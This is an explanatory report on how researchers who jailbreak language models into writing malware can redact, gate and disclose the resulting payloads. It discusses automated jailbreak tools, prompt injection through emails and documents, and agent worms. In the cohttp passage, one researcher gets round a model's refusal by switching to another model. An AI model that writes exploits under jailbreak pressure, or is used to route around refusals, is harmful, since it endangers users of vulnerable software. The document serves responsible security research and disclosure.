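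The 100 generic payloads in the invented study are scripts, so disabling them would protect very little. Even if the team compiled some of its payloads, it would have to withhold the source code, or an attacker could compile a working copy.

### Publishing only behaviour and detection rules

At this level, a team releases no code. It describes what each payload does, such as finding documents and sending them to another computer, and provides rules that help defenders recognise the payload. Readers can test the rules on harmless files and count the false alarms, but they can't confirm that the payload works. An attacker has to write the program from a brief description.

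*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) shows how to produce descriptions of malware without releasing the malware itself. Analysis tools examined each file, without running it, in a virtual machine with no network connection. Only text and numbers left that machine, and the researchers replaced any piece of a program embedded in the text with a placeholder. The descriptions were detailed enough for language models to use in deciding whether a file was malicious.

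Numerical measurements of files can also support a lot of research. *EMBER2024* (2025) provides measurements for more than 3.2 million harmless and malicious files, and researchers can use them to train and compare detectors.

A file's hash is much less useful. Joyce and colleagues identified 4,369 malware files in the reports of 14 security organisations, but the reports gave only hashes. The researchers could include only files they already had or could obtain, so they had to leave out much of the malware. A jailbreak team's readers would be worse off, because nobody outside the team has a copy of a newly generated payload. The hash also won't help an antivirus product find similar code.

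Even this level may reveal too much about an unpatched flaw. A rule that recognises an attack has to include some details of the attack, and an attacker can use them to work out where the flaw is.

### Publishing only totals

The heaviest redaction leaves only numbers, such as the attack success rate and the number of payloads of each type. Readers can check the arithmetic and compare models, but they have to trust the team about everything else, including whether its judge made mistakes. An attacker learns which model has the weakest safeguards but gets no help with the code.

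Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) took this approach in a study of secrets that scientists had published by accident. They released aggregated data but withheld their analysis code, because it could have helped others find the same secrets. Their results also show how easily authors publish something they meant to leave out.

### Leaks through companion files

#### Paper source files

Many researchers post papers on arXiv, the largest site for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. Most write them in LaTeX, which turns text files into a finished document, and arXiv publishes those text files too. Pennekamp and colleagues examined the source files of 2.7 million papers and found that 88% contained paper-specific material that readers of the finished version wouldn't see, such as authors' comments, unused files and hidden file information. Security papers contained more of it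 than other computer science papers.

In 269 papers, the authors used LaTeX redaction software that hides words in the finished document but leaves them in the source file. Another 74 submissions included a complete Git repository with its editing history. Authors also uploaded many thousands of unused files in folders with names like "backup" and "old".

None of this is evidence that working malware has leaked this way. Pennekamp and colleagues searched the files for known malware patterns, and every match was a false alarm. But a search for known patterns could easily miss a script that a model had just written.

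Authors who leak a payload in their arXiv files can't undo it by uploading a corrected version, because the old one stays public. Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* that authors also give arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute their files. Downloading 100,000 papers for that study cost only $37, so anyone who leaks a payload should assume that someone has copied it.

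Several programs are designed to clean source files before upload, but Pennekamp and colleagues found that the existing ones were unreliable. Their own program, ALC-NG, fixes about 90% of the problems. A jailbreak team should copy only the files the paper needs into an empty folder, clean them, and then read through what is left.

#### Transcripts and datasets

A transcript usually contains the full code, often in several versions because the agent runs and corrects its program. The judge's records can contain the code too. In JAWS-Bench, the judge model received the contents of every file the agent had produced, so publishing the judge's inputs would have published the payloads.

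One part of a dataset can also reveal what another part redacts. RMCBench's completion tasks contain malicious programs with gaps, but its translation tasks use complete programs from the same collection. Chen and colleagues weren't trying to hide the code, which was already public on GitHub. A team that does want to hide code has to check all parts of the release together, including any supplementary archive.

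The team should search everything it plans to publish for distinctive lines from each payload, because searching for hashes won't find code embedded in other files. It should also start a new repository for the release, without the old history.

#### Prompts that produce the code again

Publishing a successful prompt with the exact model version can make the rest of the redaction pointless, because an attacker could use them to generate new malicious code. That code will probably differ from the original, but it may still work. The developer of a hosted model may block the prompt, but it can keep working on downloaded copies because they don't change.

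A team can test its redaction before release by giving the material it plans to publish and a current coding model to a colleague who has never seen the payloads, and asking them to rebuild a few in the isolated environment. Unless the model runs locally, the test should exclude exploits for unpatched flaws, because the model's provider would see the attempt. If the colleague succeeds, the team can repeat the test with only a one-sentence description. A second success suggests that the redacted material wasn't what made rebuilding possible.

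### Redaction in the invented study

The invented team uses a different level of protection for each group of payloads. It can print parts of a few generic scripts, because they show readers what counted as harmful and give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The exploits for patched flaws need more protection, since withholding the code still delays attackers. The team publishes only a total for the other five payloads until users have a fix.

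| Group | Level of redaction | What the team publishes | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 generic scripts | Behaviour and detection rules, with a few partial examples | A short description of each script, tested detection rules, and three or four excerpts without the harmful functions | Complete scripts and successful prompts |
| 15 exploits for patched flaws | Behaviour and detection rules | The public name of each flaw, the software version, the test result and detection rules | Exploit code, code that triggers the crash, detailed pseudocode and successful prompts |
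| 5 exploits for unpatched flaws | Totals only | The number of exploits | Everything else, including the names of the software and any detection rules, until users have a fix |

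## Giving access only to approved people

Redaction removes code that some defenders need. A gated release gives the complete material only to approved applicants. It reduces the number of people who hold dangerous code, but it doesn't control what they do with it. Few researchers have tried it. In Happe and Cito's audit, authors withheld or restricted code for stated security reasons in only 7% of the attack-agent papers.

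### From application to takedown

The application form should ask who the applicant is, which payloads they want and why, where they will run them, when they will delete them and who else will have access. Applicants should have to choose specific payloads, because someone who studies keystroke recorders doesn't need ransomware.

The team then checks that the applicant is the person named on the form. A university email address is weak evidence, since former students may keep theirs and thieves can take over an account. It is safer to look up the applicant's employer independently and contact a colleague or supervisor there.

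Next, the team asks whether the stated purpose requires the code. Testing a detector requires it, but a survey of the kinds of malware that models write may need only the published descriptions. Two people should decide whether to give access and write down their reasons. This record also helps the team show that it supplied the code lawfully.

An approved applicant signs an agreement, preferably together with their employer. For working payloads, it should contain at least these terms:

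- Only the people named in the agreement may open the files.
- They may run the payloads only on isolated machines.
- They may not upload them to a public scanning service or paste them into a language model run by another company.
- They may not use them to train a model to write malware.
- They must report a suspected leak within one day.
- They must delete every copy by an agreed date and confirm this in writing.

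The agreement should leave recipients free to publish what they find. Otherwise the team could use it to silence someone who discovers that the payloads don't work.

The team should send each recipient a separate encrypted archive containing only the payloads they asked for, and send the password by another route. It can also mark each copy so that it can trace a leaked file to its recipient. For example, if a script has five places where either of two harmless wordings would work, the team can make 2⁵ = 32 different versions. It has to run each version again to check that the edits didn't break it, and record the new hash.

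Marks are easy to remove. A language model asked to rewrite the script will probably erase them, and two recipients can find them by comparing their copies. If each recipient gets a different selection of scripts, that selection is harder to disguise. The invented team keeps 20 generic scripts after peer review and can choose 15 of them in 15,504 ways, so a leak of a whole set would point to one recipient even if someone had rewritten every script. The recipient may still be innocent, because a thief could have taken the files from their computer.

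The team logs every application, decision and delivery. If a recipient breaks the agreement or changes jobs, the team revokes their access, which stops further downloads but does not delete copies the recipient already has.

Takedown means removing the material for everyone. An affected vendor may request it after learning that an exploit works against a product still in use, so the release needs a published contact address that someone monitors. When a request concerns a possible attack, the team should suspend downloads before investigating.

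### What Hugging Face's software does

Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes a built-in way to restrict access to datasets hosted on its site. Applicants must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the maintainer, who can also ask them to answer further questions and accept a statement.

By default, approval is automatic, so anyone with an account gets the files as soon as they submit the form. The maintainer has to switch on manual approval to review applicants first. The word "gated" in a paper can therefore mean that the maintainer vets applicants carefully or only records their email addresses.

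| Step | What the software does | What the maintainer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Collects contact details and answers to any added questions | Decide what to ask |
| Identity and purpose | Requires an account | Check that the answers are true |
| Agreement | Shows the terms and a box to tick | Write the terms and obtain any signature |
| Delivery | Lets only approved accounts download | Encrypt dangerous files and send passwords |
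| Marked copies | Gives everyone the same files | Make and deliver separate copies |
| Logging | Lists each request, its status and the decision time | Record the reasons and what each person received |
| Revocation | Blocks further downloads | Ask for deletion and confirmation |
| Takedown | Not part of the gate | Publish a contact address and answer requests |

Access is given to individuals, never to whole organisations, which makes it easier to see who is responsible. However, someone who changes employer keeps their access until the maintainer withdraws it. If an organisation owns the dataset, its members can open it without approval unless the maintainer turns this off. Even then, the organisation's administrators and the person who created the dataset can open it without approval.

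Maintainers can also handle applications outside Hugging Face, then use a program to approve the accepted applicants' accounts there. Hugging Face's *Gated models* gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose first users had to apply on Meta's own website.

The invented team would need to ask Hugging Face whether its content policy allows working malware in a gated repository. If it does, the team should upload only encrypted archives and send the passwords manually. Then, if a maintainer left automatic approval on by mistake, people could download the archives but not open them without a password.

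### Thirteen collections without a gate

Researchers who test models for malicious coding have mostly published their material openly. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen prompt collections released from 2023 to 2025 and found that all were open to everyone at first release. None had a takedown policy in its paper or release files. Some had a page where users could report problems, but none named a person responsible for removing content. Five stated no licence in the places the review checked, so it was unclear what other researchers were allowed to do with them.

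The review mainly covers prompts, which are less dangerous than model outputs because an attacker still needs a model that will comply. Some collections, such as RMCBench, also contain malicious code. But because the review surveys prompt collections, it can't show how researchers handle the payloads their own tests produce. They may publish the prompts and keep the outputs private.

Young and Moody recommend that future collections name a maintainer, give an address for removal requests and consider limiting access to approved people if their prompts produce fully working malicious programs. They argue that open access removes one of the few obstacles to copying a collection in bulk. They recommend their own restricted prompt bank as an example and disclose the connection. Their count of open collections is easy to check and doesn't depend on that connection. Their case for restricting access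 is weaker, because they present no evidence that it reduces misuse, and they leave open how strict the restrictions should be.

### What existing schemes protect

Young and Moody built a prompt bank of 1,554 requests for malicious code from four public collections. They plan to release the prompts through gated access on Hugging Face once the final version of the paper is ready, and to publish the labels and software openly. Access is for "bona fide researchers" who measure refusals, improve safety training or study how refusals work inside a model. Users may not train models to write more malicious code.

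The prompt bank has unusually clear takedown terms. If an author of one of the four collections requests removal, the maintainers promise to reply within five business days and delete the prompt text within 30 days. They keep the labels so that others can still check the statistics. The 30-day deadline may be reasonable for a copyright complaint but would be far too long for an exploit that criminals are using.

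Restricting access to the prompt bank protects little, because every prompt was already public. Someone who is refused access can go to the four original collections, and the openly published labels would help them find the same prompts. The prompt bank is more useful as a model for written access terms than as evidence that restricting access works.

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that automatically jailbreaks coding agents and stores its successes in a memory that guides later attempts. According to the paper, the code and data are on GitHub, but the ethics statement restricts access to the full set of successful prompts and the accumulated memory. The statement doesn't explain how other researchers can apply for access.

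Their own experiments suggest that withholding the memory achieves little. The memory does help the program, since switching it off lowered the attack success rate from 70% to 61% against one agent and from 78% to 68% against another. But starting with 36 stored successes gave a rate of 71%, compared with 72% when the memory started empty. Anyone who runs the program can therefore build up a useful memory without the restricted one. Restricting the successful prompts is more worthwhile, because a copied prompt may work immediately.

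Of these schemes, ExploitTotal.ai comes closest to controlling access to payloads, because it restricts working exploits. Anyday Security announced the service in November 2026, along with its tests of GLM 5.3. Anyone can see whether AI could turn a listed flaw into an exploit, but only "verified defenders" can download the working code. Anyday doesn't explain in the announcement how it verifies them, and it has a commercial reason to approve potential customers. Attackers can also use the public results to choose which flaws to try with their own models.

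Restrictions on access can also weaken when other people reuse the material. The h4rm3l dataset records how well combinations of jailbreak methods worked on six models, and access to the original is restricted. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l*, a page in a later database of test results, therefore leaves out the text of the questions, but its sample answers include complete attack prompts and the models' replies. An access agreement should name the derived material it covers, including transcripts, reworded prompts and judge records, because people can easily read a rule about "the dataset" too narrowly.

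#### Keeping the material and running the test

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) keeps its test material private. Researchers submit the system they want to test, and the maintainers review the request and run the evaluation themselves. The benchmark tests how AI agents handle prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. It has 215 test scenarios involving 24 workplace services, such as Gmail and Salesforce.

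The researchers get back attack success rates by attack type and service, and measures of how well the system still does its normal work. They can also ask for the verdict on each scenario, except for a hidden fifth of the set. They never receive the scenarios, the attack text or the transcripts. The software and the descriptions of the services are public, so anyone can build a similar test.

Dingeto and Leeney keep the scenarios closed mainly to stop them from entering models' training data, since a model could then score well because it had already seen the test. The maintainers can also notice misuse when they review each request. But each evaluation takes days, and applicants have to let the maintainers run their system.

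This design would suit some uses of malicious code. A researcher could send the invented team a malware detector, and the team could run it on the 20 scripts and report how many it caught. No payload would leave the laboratory. But the researcher couldn't examine the scripts that the detector missed, and examining them is often the most useful part of such a test.

### How well gates work

The descriptions of these schemes give little evidence of how well the schemes work. Hugging Face's manuals give no approval rates or typical waiting times. They include a sample notice that mentions a review of two to three days, but only as an example of what a maintainer might write. Young and Moody had not yet opened their gate when they described it, so they had no results to report.

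Maintainers could easily supply some of this evidence. Hugging Face lets them download the time of every request and decision, so they can calculate the approval rate and the median wait. They should publish both figures each year, along with the number of known leaks. A low number would be hard to interpret because many leaks would go unnoticed.

#### Leaks and copies

Every approval adds another person who could leak the code or have it stolen. If each recipient independently has probability p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be 18% for ten recipients and 64% for fifty. Approving everyone who has a plausible reason may therefore only delay the code becoming public.

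Delay can still be worthwhile for an exploit of a patched flaw, because more users install the fix in the meantime. It is not enough for an exploit of an unpatched flaw, so the hypothetical team shouldn't include its five such exploits in a gated release.

The team can't take back a copy after sending it, so it has to prevent harm before delivery. It can send fewer payloads, approve fewer people, or run the test itself, as AgentRedBench does. Agreements and marked copies discourage careless sharing by people with a reputation or job to lose, but they do little against someone who applied under a false name.

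#### Fairness to applicants

Vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions, because their identity is easier to check and refusing them is more embarrassing. This is unfair to independent researchers and poor security, since an impostor would probably claim to work somewhere famous. The team can publish its criteria in advance and judge applicants on their purpose and precautions. It can also accept a reference from anyone whose identity it can confirm, and offer to run tests for people who have no isolated machine. These steps don't fully solve the problem, because a stranger with no references is still harder to check.

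Applicants also have little protection against a bad decision. Hugging Face lets a maintainer reject someone without giving a reason, and that person can't apply again unless the maintainer reopens the request. In *Gated Repo Access*, a discussion on Hugging Face's user forum, one person replied that approval is between the applicant and the maintainer, and that outsiders can do almost nothing. This is one person's opinion, but it fits how the software works.

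Secretly refusing access is a particular problem in research because a team could turn away the people most likely to find its mistakes. A reviewer can privately confirm that the payloads work, but that doesn't show whether the team treats later applicants fairly. The team could publish how many requests it refuses and the reasons in broad categories, and let someone independent of both the team and the model developer hear appeals.

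#### When maintainers leave

Someone has to maintain an approval system for years, and many researchers have short contracts. If nobody maintains it, applications that need manual approval go unanswered, while automatic approval keeps giving people the files with nobody watching, which is worse for dangerous material.

A team can reduce this risk by putting the dataset under an organisation's account, because Hugging Face then emails new requests to the first five administrators by default. It should also name a second maintainer and set a date on which access closes unless somebody renews it. Closing access is unfair to later researchers, but it helps protect the people whom the exploits could harm if nobody were managing requests.

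### Two applications to the invented team

After peer review, the invented team offers its 20 remaining generic scripts and the 15 exploits for patched flaws to approved applicants. The five exploits for unpatched flaws are not on offer. It receives two applications:

| | Security analyst | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A two-person firm that the team has never heard of | A famous university |
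| Material requested | 15 generic scripts | Every payload, including the five exploits for unpatched flaws |
| Purpose | Testing whether the firm's detection rules recognise malware written by a model | "Research on AI malware", including training a model on the code |
| People with access | The analyst and one named colleague | The professor and an unnamed group of students |
| Place | One computer with no network connection | A server shared by the department |
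| Deletion | After three months | No date |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The team approves the analyst because the analyst's purpose requires complete scripts and a leak of generic scripts would do little harm. The team doesn't know the firm, so it finds the firm in the national company register and speaks to a former employer of the analyst. It then sends a selection of 15 scripts that no other recipient has, and both members of the firm sign the agreement.

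The professor's identity is easy to confirm, but that doesn't justify the request. The flaws behind the five exploits have no fix, so a leak from the shared server could endanger every user of the affected software. A model trained on the payloads might write more malware, and the agreement forbids such training. The team also can't hold unnamed students to any terms.

The team explains these reasons to the professor and offers two alternatives. It can run the group's malware detector on the scripts itself, or consider a new application for particular scripts that names the users, specifies an isolated machine and rules out training. It leaves the request on Hugging Face pending for a month, because a formal rejection would prevent the professor from sending a better request.

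## Telling the companies affected

Affected vendors and model developers can't apply for access to code they don't know exists, so the research team has to contact them. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix a flaw, then publish after an agreed delay. Security specialists developed this method for flaws in ordinary software, and it suits the exploits from a jailbreak study better than the jailbreak itself.

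### Four recipients

Each recipient needs only part of the collection, and sending all of it to everyone would spread its most dangerous parts further than necessary. "Hosts" in the table are websites, such as GitHub, where a copy of a payload has appeared.

| Recipient | What to send | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Affected vendor | The flaw, the versions tested and a way to reproduce it | The jailbreak prompt, and flaws in other vendors' products |
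| Model developer | The successful prompts, the exact model version, the dates and how often each prompt worked | Exploits for unpatched flaws |
| Security companies | Samples of generic malware, their hashes and a description of what they do | Successful prompts, and exploits that still have no fix |
| Hosts | The address and hash of each file to remove, and a contact person | The code itself |

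The report to the model developer needs the most care, because the transcript of a successful jailbreak usually contains the exploit. The developer doesn't need details of an unpatched flaw in another company's product, so the team can cut the exploit from the transcript and give the time and identifier of each request instead. The team should also warn the affected vendor that the developer's logs may still contain the exploit.

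If no copy of the code has leaked, evaluators should tell the affected vendor first, because its users are in danger and a fix takes time to write. They should tell the model developer within a day or two, since others may be able to use the same jailbreak to get similar exploits. Security companies can receive generic malware at any time, but they should receive an exploit only once users have a fix, or earlier with the vendor's consent if attacks have begun.

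If the code leaks, the team should immediately contact the host, before the vendor, because people can keep downloading the code until it is removed. The team should tell the vendor the same day that outsiders may have the exploit.

### Channels, deadlines and silence

Vendors list their security contacts in different places. Large companies usually have a reporting page, many websites have a security.txt file that gives a contact address, and projects on GitHub can turn on a private reporting form. The OCaml programming language project asks people to report serious flaws by private email or in a private GitHub issue, but accepts public reports of old or minor ones.

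OCaml's security team doesn't use PGP, the traditional software for encrypting email, so researchers can't assume they will find an encrypted mailbox. In their first message, they should say only that they have a serious flaw to report and ask where to send the details. They can then send the details in an encrypted archive and the password by another route. A version of the exploit that only writes a harmless file is often enough to convince a vendor, and it is less useful to a thief than the original.

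The first message should also propose a publication date. The OCaml security team promises a first reply within three working days and usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for flaws in widely used software, also gives vendors 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes after 45 days.

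Many vendors now receive more reports than they can handle. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He couldn't ignore them, because about three quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub now also takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw, up from two or three days.

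A team can help by testing each exploit on the current release before reporting it, sending one flaw per message and offering a fix. It also shouldn't delay the release of a fix to wait for a CVE number. Craig-Wood publishes his fixes with the number marked as pending.

If nobody answers within a week, the team should try another contact, such as a developer named in the project's files. After two weeks, it can ask a coordinator for help. The CERT Coordination Center and many national cybersecurity agencies take such cases, and the OCaml security team contacts the maintainers of OCaml packages on a reporter's behalf.

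Reporting a flaw repeatedly can get it fixed, though slowly. One person had disclosed a flaw in OCaml twice before reporting it to the security team in November 2025. Fixed versions came out 98 days later, after tests of the first patch exposed further problems.

If the company hasn't replied by the deadline, the team doesn't have to publish the exploit. It can ask the coordinator to warn users and suggest a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature. Attackers can also learn from any warning where to look. If users can do nothing to protect themselves and nobody is attacking them, waiting longer is probably safer.

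### Why a jailbreak is harder to report than a software flaw

A flaw in ordinary software usually has one owner, who can remove it by changing the code. A jailbreak exploits what a model learned in training, which its developer can't edit out directly. The developer can train the model to refuse the prompt or add a filter, but a reworded prompt may still work, and a stricter filter may also block professional malware researchers. When OpenAI began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks for a similar reason, saying they were not separate bugs it could fix directly.

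When a developer improves the safeguards of a hosted model, every user gets the change at once, without having to install a patch. Waiting 90 days for a fix makes little sense for a downloadable model, because most copies will be just as vulnerable afterwards.

One jailbreak may also affect many companies. In September 2025, a researcher using a prompt to generate examples of misbehaving AI agents found that a slightly changed version produced dangerous answers on almost any subject. Within about three days it worked on three of four leading models. The researcher began reporting it that month to every developer they could find a way to contact, and later tested it on 23 models from seven companies. It failed completely on recent Anthropic models but worked almost every time on the DeepSeek models.

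The same researcher found that Grok models had become much more resistant since 2025, but couldn't confirm that their developer had fixed this particular jailbreak. Software vendors normally announce a fix and credit the person who reported the flaw, but someone who reports a jailbreak may never learn whether anyone acted on it.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer who tries a reported prompt once and gets a refusal may conclude that the report is wrong. The team should say how many times it tried each prompt, how many attempts succeeded and how it judged success. For malicious code, it should say whether the code ran and did harm or only looked harmful.

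#### Uneven channels

Developers have different rules for reporting jailbreaks. Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the feedback button in its products. Anthropic has an email address for safety problems with its models and has paid invited researchers to look for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. These rules change often, so a team should check them just before it reports. A feedback button is a poor way to send 120 working payloads, and a team that finds no better channel should ask the company's security staff for a named contact.

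Reporting a jailbreak can also mean admitting to breaking the developer's terms. A team that had permission to test avoids this problem and probably already has a contact at the company.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to every company concerned. The shared infrastructure would help most when a jailbreak works on many models, because the finder could send one report instead of looking for each company's reporting channel. But whoever ran it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks and have to protect it from theft.

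### Two reasons for telling no developer

Happe and Cito's audit suggested that researchers who bypass a model's safeguards often tell nobody. Two 2026 papers, ADVERSA and REPRO, explain why their authors didn't notify the developers.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used a specially trained model to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 over several messages. Four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and one of these produced a script for flooding a network with traffic. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the developers because the successful prompts used well-known kinds of pretext and the study found no new technical flaw.

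The paper's precautions weaken this reason. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers more than the published descriptions would. Wording that is useful to an attacker is also useful to a developer trying to block the attack. The developers already knew that such pretexts sometimes work, but they didn't know that these ones had worked on their current models, three of them on the first message.

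The study's small size would be a better argument for not telling the companies. It had only one conversation for each combination of model and request, so a developer would have learned little about how often the prompts succeed. But four transcripts are easy to send, and Owiredu-Ashley, who offers the material to researchers who ask, could have offered it to the three companies first.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, present a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until a judge model decides that the target has complied. They report success on every request they tried, across 36 models, and give three reasons for not notifying the developers beforehand:

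- The harmful requests came from public collections that developers already use for testing.
- The program's methods came from published research.
- They did not release the full set of successful prompts.

The first reason applies to the request but not to the jailbreak, because a developer may know that people will ask for malware without knowing which wording makes a model write it. The second reason is true of the ingredients, but Alotaibi and Ahmed present the program's ability to combine them into new attacks as one of its main contributions.

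The third reason is weak because Alotaibi and Ahmed released the program, its library of strategies and its starting prompts. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can use these to produce new jailbreaks, and they encourage people to do so for their own models. Withholding the original prompts therefore hinders developers more than attackers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed promise to share the attacks on a developer's models, with the dates and settings, if the developer asks. This helps somewhat, but the developer has to notice the paper first. If the two researchers find unreported attack structures in future work, they also intend to notify developers in advance.

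The team has a fair practical objection to notifying developers, although it doesn't raise it. Some of the 36 models are years old or downloadable, and a report about those would change little. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the attacks might not work when developers test them. The team could have addressed both problems by reporting a checked sample of attacks on the hosted models still in use.

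### Withholding names while vendors work on repairs

More effort went into disclosure for two papers about agent software. Both cover flaws in particular programs with known maintainers, which makes disclosure easier than it is for a jailbreak.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, show how malicious text can spread between AI agents. An agent saves the text in a file, later rereads it as part of its instructions and passes it to other agents. They demonstrated this on three open-source agent frameworks and told the maintainers of all three before publishing. They call the frameworks A, B and C, and are withholding the real names, version numbers, malicious texts and attack scripts until the maintainers have protections in place or an agreed date arrives.

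*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) examines how systems handle an agent's request to use a tool, for example to cancel a booking. One program checks the request and another carries it out. If they read it differently, the first can approve one action while the second performs another.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent nine private reports to eight projects, each as soon as they confirmed a problem with security consequences. While a report is open, they identify the component only by a letter and leave the inputs that trigger the problem out of their published software. They plan to restore this material in a later version of the paper. Readers can already check the results for every other component, so they lose relatively little during the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy.

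They also explain why they left one finding unreported. It required an input that no model produced in their tests, and an attacker able to insert that input could already control the agent's request. This explanation is stronger than ADVERSA's, which says only that the general method was known, because it shows that the finding gives an attacker nothing extra.

Replacing names with letters offers limited protection. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz acknowledge that a reader who knows a component may recognise it from its behaviour. The agent-worm paper describes how to search a framework's source code for places where malicious text can enter, so an attacker could try the same search on every popular open-source framework without knowing which three Zha and Wang tested.

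### Exploitarium

On 27 June 2026 a researcher using the pseudonym "bikini" published about 15 exploits on GitHub without telling the maintainers of the affected software. The collection, called Exploitarium, grew to more than 30 within days, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*. The exploits targeted widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the video player VLC and the compression program 7-Zip. The researcher had used OpenAI's models to automate the search for flaws, feeding programs unusual data until they failed.

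The researcher had been through coordinated disclosure before but chose not to use it this time. The researcher told Poireault that publishing current exploits was "the best way for people to learn and become allured into the field". People lose interest if they can read only about flaws that no longer work, and having to install outdated software discourages beginners.

Researchers can remove this difficulty for beginners without putting anyone at risk. Lee and Brumley's ready-made test packages, for example, save learners from having to find outdated software. Beginners learn much the same skills from a flaw that vendors fixed last year as from a new, unfixed one. The new flaw may attract more people, but it puts the software's users at risk.

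The response was fast, and volunteers and maintainers did most of the work. Twelve of the flaws soon had CVE numbers, as did a more serious one in libssh2, which programs use to connect securely to other computers. Maintainers repaired some of the flaws. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, wrote 44 detection rules and gave them away. The libssh2 flaw lets an attacker run code on another machine without logging in, and Andrews told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting it. When Poireault wrote, the fix was in the project's development code but not yet in a release.

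Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same libssh2 flaw through formal channels. It is unclear from this case whether Exploitarium caused the attacks, since attackers might have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from Madani's disclosure. But an exploit that anyone could copy made attacks easier while users had no finished release to install.

### When a hint is enough

Coordinated disclosure depends on attackers not finding the flaw during the embargo. AI makes it more likely that they will, because a model that found a flaw for one person can find it for another. In one Linux case in 2026, a second researcher reported the same flaw nine hours after the first. The first researcher had posted the fix in public without mentioning its importance, as is common in Linux development. Somebody recognised what the fix was for and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

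#### The cohttp case

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, maintains cohttp, a component that OCaml programs use to handle web traffic. In August 2026 he fixed a flaw that let an attacker request files outside the folder a web server was meant to share. According to *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026), a model had found the flaw, and the report reached him through a private chat channel.

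Madhavapeddy posted the proposed fix publicly so that more people could check it. About ten minutes later, his own web server received requests attempting to exploit the same kind of flaw. He concludes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) that the usual embargoes no longer gain open-source projects much time. Cornelißen dates the public fix to 14 August, and Madhavapeddy released the repaired version on 22 August, so attackers could study the fix for eight days before users could install it.

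The ten-minute timing could be a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try this kind of attack on web servers. Madhavapeddy's experiment is stronger evidence. Before he published the fix, he gave an AI agent only a rough idea of where to look. In under a minute it had a working exploit against a server on his own machine, and it also found several related problems. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

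The case shows how little has to leak, though it doesn't show that private embargoes fail, because he had chosen to discuss the fix in public. A remark in a busy chat channel or the title of a forthcoming talk might be enough. A jailbreak team that names the affected product in a paper may give attackers all they need, even if it leaves out the exploit.

#### Proposed remedies

A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists three of Madhavapeddy's proposals. The first is to develop fixes in private, so that the change and the release become public together. This would have prevented the wait in the cohttp case. But fewer people check a private fix, and a faulty one may force the project to start again.

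The second is to release software continuously, so that a fix reaches users within hours of being finished. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) also identifies faster patching and releases as the main need. This helps users whose software updates itself, but does little for a hospital that has to test every change to a device.

The third is virtual patching, in which a company that carries a website's traffic blocks requests that look like the attack before they reach the faulty software. It can protect many sites at once, including those with inattentive owners. It works for web flaws like the one in cohttp, but it can't protect someone who opens a malicious video file on a laptop.

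Some people would keep embargoes but shorten them to days. A shorter embargo gives others less time to find the same flaw, and AI tools can help maintainers write fixes faster. But it puts more pressure on people like Craig-Wood who already have too many reports.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, chose a different solution after receiving about ten reports a day. Stenberg (2026) explains in his weekly newsletter that, from 26 October 2026, the project handles flaws of low or medium severity in public and keeps only high and critical ones private. This saves work and lets more people help. The risk is that the security team will underrate a flaw and reveal it before the fix is ready.

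These cases are a reason for a jailbreak team to give vendors short deadlines. A model wrote the team's exploits, and anyone with access to that model or a similar one may be able to get them too. A 45-day deadline with extensions for vendors that are making progress seems more sensible than an automatic 90 days. The team should also ask each vendor not to publish the fix before users can install it.

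### The invented study's five exploits

The invented team first reruns the five exploits on the latest releases. It searches public records for the flaws without describing them to a hosted model. The exploits affect four products, and the team writes to each vendor separately so that none learns about another's flaw. In each first message, the team proposes a 45-day deadline.

| Exploits | Affected vendor | Response | Outcome |
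|---|---|---|---|
| P-117 and one other | An open-source web component with two maintainers | Confirms both flaws on day 2 | The maintainers write the fix in private with the team's help and release it on day 12 |
| One | A large software company | Confirms the flaw on day 6 and already knew about it | The company releases its fix on day 30 |
| One | A maker of hospital devices | Confirms the flaw on day 10 and asks for more time | The fix appears on day 80, and the team waits until most hospitals have installed it |
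| One | A small program with one maintainer | Never answers | A coordinator takes over on day 14 and advises users on day 45 to remove the program |

The team agrees to the device maker's request because the company sends regular progress reports and hospitals can't update quickly. The team would shorten the deadline if it saw signs of an attack. A warning about the abandoned program is useful because users can protect themselves by removing the program.

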